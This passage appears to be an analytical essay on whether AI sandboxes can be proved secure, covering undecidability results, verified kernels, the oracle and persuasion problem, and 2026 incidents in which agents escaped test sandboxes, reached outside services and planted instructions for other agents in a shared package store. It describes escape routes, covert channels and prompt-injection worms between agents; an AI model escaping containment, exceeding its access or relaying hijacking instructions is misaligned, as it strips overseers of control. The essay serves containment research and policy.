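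Staged release relies on monitoring to detect problems. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divides oversight into auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. The last two can partly compensate when a model recognises that it is being tested, because they examine its behaviour in real use. But Taylor and colleagues find that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

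Before the first stage, the developer should decide which failures will trigger a return to the old version and who can order it, and check whether the old version will still work with data the new one has changed. Rolling back stops further harm but cannot undo a password leak or unsend an e-mail. Once a developer has published a model's weights, rolling back is impossible because other people have copies. A staged release reveals faults by exposing a few users to them, so it cannot replace containment when even one failure would be unacceptable.

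## Whether a sandbox can be proved secure

When a single failure would be unacceptable, an evaluator would prefer a proof that no candidate can get out, because passing tests is not enough. Keeping software up to date does not provide that proof. In Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), GPT-5.6-Cyber escaped from an ordinary virtual machine three times. It first used flaws that had recently become public. After the tester installed every update, the model used public flaws whose fixes had not yet reached those updates. The tester then rebuilt the virtual machine's software from the newest source code, and the model found several flaws that were not publicly known.

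Some computer scientists use correct mathematics to argue that nobody can prove containment, even in principle, but that mathematics rules out less than it first seems to.

### From the halting problem to viruses

A yes-or-no question about programs is decidable if some program always finishes and always answers it correctly. In the 1930s, Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently showed that the halting problem, whether a given program will ever stop on a given input, is undecidable. The usual proof is short:

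1. Suppose that a program H always answers correctly.
2. Write a program C that reads the text of any program and asks H whether that program stops when given its own text. If H answers yes, C runs forever. If H answers no, C stops.
3. Give C its own text. Whatever H answers, C does the opposite, so H is wrong and cannot exist.

The proof allows H to be right about a great many programs, just not all of them.

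Fred Cohen applied the same idea to security in *Computer Viruses* (1987), which defines a virus as a program that can change other programs to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one. Suppose that a detector D can always tell whether a program is a virus. Cohen's counterexample is a program that runs D on itself and infects other programs only if D classifies it as harmless. If D classifies it as a virus, it infects nothing, and if D classifies it as harmless, it infects other programs, so D is wrong in both cases.

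The problem remains if a detector watches what a program does instead of reading its code. A compiler, which translates source code into runnable programs, can compile a new version of itself. That makes it a virus by Cohen's definition, even though this is a normal use of a compiler. It does this only for certain inputs, so the detector would have to judge the inputs, which are also programs.

Cohen also shows that no program can always tell whether two evolved versions of a virus are equivalent, so screening an optimiser's output against a list of known dangerous programs may fail to recognise a variant of one. Cohen adds that any particular virus can be caught by some detector, but that no detector can catch every virus.

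### The argument about superintelligence

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, extend the argument to a hypothetical system far more intelligent than any person. They describe it as a program R that receives the state of the world, D, as its input and acts on the world according to its output. R is containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict that it will harm people, and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a perfect judge of harm, which they call Harm(R, D). The proof that no such judge exists has four steps:

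1. Take any program T and any input I.
2. Write a program called HaltHarm that runs T on I and, if T stops, does something that harms people.
3. HaltHarm then does harm exactly when T stops.
4. A perfect judge of harm could therefore tell us whether any program stops on any input. Nothing can do that, so there is no perfect judge.

For example, T could check the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first that is not the sum of two primes. HaltHarm is then harmless only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, meaning that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. A procedure that always judged harm correctly would have to settle the conjecture to decide whether HaltHarm was safe.

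To apply this to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that it can simulate any other program and that its language contains at least one operation that harms people. They also cite Rice's theorem, under which no program can decide in every case whether another program's behaviour has a given property, if some programs have that property and others lack it.

"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" uses busy beavers, tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before stopping, to show how hard it is to predict what a program will do. The best known busy beaver with five working states stops after 47,176,870 steps. In 2016, about 40 other programs of the same size were still unresolved, and the paper argues that judging a superintelligence must be harder than judging these. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge published a computer-checked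 proof that no program of that size runs longer before stopping. People can therefore answer every case that matters to them even when a question is undecidable in general, although it took decades in this example.

### What the result leaves open

The definition of "containable" is very demanding because the control strategy must stop every harmful action and allow every harmless one. A checker is much easier to build if it may reject some harmless programs. For example, it could accept only programs whose loops all repeat a fixed number of times. Those programs always halt, so the checker never has to solve the halting problem. It will also reject many good programs, which makes it less useful but doesn't make it unsafe.

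The proof itself relies on a form of containment. HaltHarm runs T before doing anything harmful, so that first stage must be safe. Alfonseca and colleagues say it is, because a Turing machine, the idealised computer on which T runs, "is isolated from the external world". Their theorem thus assumes that an arbitrary program can run harmlessly if it cannot act on anything. They show only that it is impossible to predict whether a program will do harm once it has a harmful action available.

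A sandbox can remove a program's ability to write to the host's disk. The answer to whether a program will write there is then no for every program inside, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply. Time limits work in a similar way. An evaluator can stop every program after a million steps without determining whether the five-state busy beaver champion would ever have stopped by itself.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They acknowledge formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program has a required property, but say it works only for very restricted programs and inputs, such as those used in train scheduling. They say a superintelligence that helped with epidemics or climate change would need a general programming language and the state of the world as input. This is a good objection to verifying the superintelligence but a weaker one to verifying the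 sandbox, which can be a small, restricted program even when the program inside it is not.

Their objection applies again when the system has to do something useful outside the sandbox. A machine that can order chemicals for a vaccine can also order them for a poison, and removing the harmful action would remove the useful one, so evaluators have to rely on imperfect judgement. Evans (2017) writes of such results, in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless" and that engineers should look for solutions that work well in practice.

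### How one proof can cover every program

Ray's claim that Tierra's organisms are only data on a real machine shows what a proof about a sandbox would look like. Ray argued from the design and did not prove the claim, but a proof could proceed as follows:

1. State the property: running an organism changes nothing except the soup and the simulated processors.
2. Check that the property holds before the first instruction runs.
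3. For each of Tierra's 32 instructions, show that carrying it out preserves the property, whatever the soup contains.
4. Conclude that the property holds after any number of instructions.

Thirty-two cases are enough to cover every organism that could evolve, because the proof is about the interpreter, which does not evolve. The proof does not require predicting what an organism will do or whether it will stop.

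The result covers only the property in the first step. It would not limit how much processor time Tierra used or cover information that tping revealed to other people. Adding an instruction that sends messages would require another case in the proof, along with a definition of which messages are acceptable.

### What a verified kernel proves

Ordinary programs run on a real processor under an operating system, so the corresponding proof has to cover the kernel. The best-known kernel with such a proof is seL4, which Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) describe in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel*. It has about 8,700 lines of C code, whereas Linux has tens of millions of lines. seL4 manages memory, shares out processor time and passes messages, and leaves files, networking and most device control to programs outside the kernel.

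The team wrote an exact description of what the kernel should do and proved, with a computer checking each step, that the C code never does anything else. This rules out whole classes of fault, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. Later proofs showed that the description enforces isolation by preventing programs from changing data they have no permission to change. The original proof was about 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years. Language models that write computer-checked proofs may greatly reduce this effort.

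A verified kernel would have removed many of the flaws that GPT-5.6-Cyber used. Schneier quotes the tester as saying that an ordinary virtual machine has "simply too much attack surface", meaning too much code that an attacker can reach. Andronchik and Lokhmakov compared sandboxes and found that the number of device entries visible from inside ranged from 15 in gVisor to 268 in Daytona's container. A proof about the barrier has to cover every device entry that leads outside the sandbox.

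Even a correct proof depends on assumptions about everything the kernel relies on.

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The processor behaves as the proof's model of it says | In 2018, researchers revealed Meltdown, a processor flaw that let ordinary programs read the kernel's memory |
| Devices access only the memory they should | A network card or graphics processor with direct access to memory can bypass the kernel's checks |
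| Permissions are correct when the system starts | Somebody gives the candidate a network connection it should not have |
| Trusted programs outside the kernel are sound | A candidate sends a request that makes a broker misuse its own access |

Covert channels are another gap, since the seL4 secrecy proofs don't cover timing. Andronchik and Lokhmakov's tests also excluded leaks through shared hardware and attacks on the software that manages the sandboxes.

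The third and fourth assumptions matter most for the incidents of 2026. A verified kernel under Anthropic's test machines would still have carried traffic to the open internet, because the configuration allowed it. One under OpenAI's test machines would still have delivered each agent's requests to the flawed package store.

Cohen demonstrated this kind of failure in 1984. The target was a computer built around the Bell–LaPadula policy, which protects secrets by forbidding users to read material above their security level or write to levels below it. After 26 hours of computer time, a virus could move from one level to a higher one. It exploited no flaw, since the policy does not prevent infections from moving up. Cohen concluded that provably correct protection is possible but only as good as the security policy it enforces.

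Writing a sufficient policy for an agent is harder than listing the addresses it may contact. The Coalition for Secure AI discusses an agent whose permissions specified which part of a gym's booking system it could use, but not whose reservations it could change. Even a perfect sandbox enforcing those permissions would not have stopped the agent from changing other people's reservations.

### A useful system has outputs

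Long before agents could attack their sandboxes, researchers debated whether any sandbox could contain an AI much more intelligent than its operators. In *Thinking Inside the Box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) considered an "oracle", an AI that affects the world only by answering questions. They thought an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, asked how to build a container for testing an AI of unknown ability and motives. They worried that such a system might tamper with its tests, copy itself to the internet or persuade its operators to do something dangerous.

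Persuasion is the hardest of these to address with a proof. A system with no outputs is useless, so somebody will eventually read its answers or run its code. That person then acts differently, so the system has affected the world even though every barrier held. According to Alfonseca and colleagues, the philosopher Nick Bostrom holds that safety cannot be fully guaranteed with even a minimal communication channel, while complete isolation gives up the system's benefits. Cohen had reached the same dilemma with viruses. Isolation was the only policy Cohen could prove safe, but it was unacceptable to anyone who wanted to benefit from other people's work.

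One response is to limit how much information the system can send out. A system that gives one yes-or-no answer a day sends 365 bits a year, too few to carry a sizable program. But a single bit can do great harm if the question is whether to launch a missile, so the questions must also be chosen carefully.

Another approach is to have a machine read the output first. If people want to know whether a theorem is true, for example, the system can write a proof in a formal language for a small checker to verify. The operators see only "valid" or "invalid", so the system cannot persuade them with its wording. If the checker is sound, the system cannot make them believe a false theorem; it can only withhold a proof. Few tasks can be checked this way, because the checker needs an exact definition of a correct answer, and nobody has one for a good medical treatment or a fair law.

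A sceptic can also reply that these arguments concern an extraordinarily persuasive system. One of AISI's agents failed to persuade the software maintainer it was pressing, which is mildly reassuring about that agent but does not guarantee that later ones will fail too.

Carlsmith (2025), in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, identifies strategies that humans could not have thought of as the central difficulty in restricting what an AI can do. A proof helps with part of this, because it covers every sequence of actions within its model, including those no person could have invented. The model may include seizing the network card, but it does not include talking an engineer into changing the settings, and no mathematical model of engineers would be good enough to cover that.

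### Green's worry about separate sandboxes

The incidents of 2026 made whether a sandbox can be proved secure a practical question. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Green (2026), a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, mostly assesses other people's arguments. Green does not excuse OpenAI's engineering. After the package store crashed in July, OpenAI rebuilt it without fixing a flaw in its Linux kernel that had been public for weeks. In September, OpenAI announced that it was pausing further training of its latest internal model because an agent had reached an outside chatbot through the system that looks up internet addresses.

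Green's more general concern is how agents influence one another. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about sandboxes, Green points out that agents in separate sandboxes left instructions for each other in a shared package store, and that these changed what the recipients did. A worm needs a payload that hijacks an agent and an agent that carries the payload to the next one. Both are present if people's personal agents take the place of OpenAI's test agents, and e-mail, Slack and shared documents take the place of the package store. OpenAI's researchers have shown that models will pass on malicious instructions that copy themselves, though Green knows of no case outside research.

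This undermines Ray's comparison of Tierra's messages with e-mail, which a mail program treats only as data. An agent that reads an e-mail may treat it as an instruction. Cohen noted in 1987 that data and programs do not differ fundamentally, since information has meaning only when something interprets it. By his analysis, an infection can spread wherever users share information, pass it on and can interpret it as a program, and networked personal agents are designed to do all three. An agent in its own sandbox is not isolated if it can still read what the others write.

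### The case for ordinary engineering faults

Many security practitioners think the incidents show only that AI companies neglected basic precautions. Thomas Ptacek, a security engineer whom Willison quotes, believes that an open-weight model from 2025 with suitable attack software could have done the same in most networks. He thinks the events are surprising only to people who assumed that OpenAI's sandboxes were better. This view also fits what happened at the cloud company Modal, where one agent ran code in sandboxes. Modal's chief technology officer said that a customer had left them open to anyone on the internet and that Modal's own isolation had held. According to The Stack, OpenAI likewise blamed the package store, not the design of its sandboxes.

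Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, take a middle position. They see the incidents mainly as a security problem and think known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. But they disagree that applying thirty-year-old security practice is enough, because more capable agents will need better controls. They also admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. If companies with this much money and expertise fail to take them, a method that works only when everyone applies it correctly offers less protection in practice than in theory.

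### What would settle the disagreement

To make their case, those who think sandboxing is insufficient would need an escape from a sandbox that was correctly configured, fully updated and built to withstand an attacker of that ability. GPT-5.6-Cyber's third escape comes closest, because updates could not have stopped it. But it escaped from a general-purpose virtual machine on a programmer's computer, which is little evidence about a small verified kernel with few devices. For Green's worm, the equivalent evidence would be an infection that spread between well-isolated agents through channels they could not do without. An infection through the e-mail that a personal assistant exists to read would support Green, while one through a shared package store would support the engineers if each agent could easily have had its own, as OpenAI's could.

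The engineers would need to show that a well-built sandbox holds the same agents, on the same tasks, while still letting them do useful work. Preventing a past incident is easier, because the designer already knows which route to close. Researchers could test Ptacek's claim directly by giving a 2025 model a copy of OpenAI's setup, with the package store's flaws intact and no hints about where they are. If the model escaped, the sandbox would explain the incident better than any new ability of the agents. If the model failed to escape, a sounder store would still have helped, as the engineers say, but the threat would be newer than they suggest.

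*An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), signed by 420 scientists in October, calls for both more predictable models and stronger sandboxes. The signatories want organisations to start by disconnecting any model capable of cyberattacks from the internet. They also propose an international body that would record containment failures and eventually publish the records. With full records, investigators could count how many escapes began with a wrong setting, how many with a known but unfixed flaw, and how many with a flaw that nobody could have known about.
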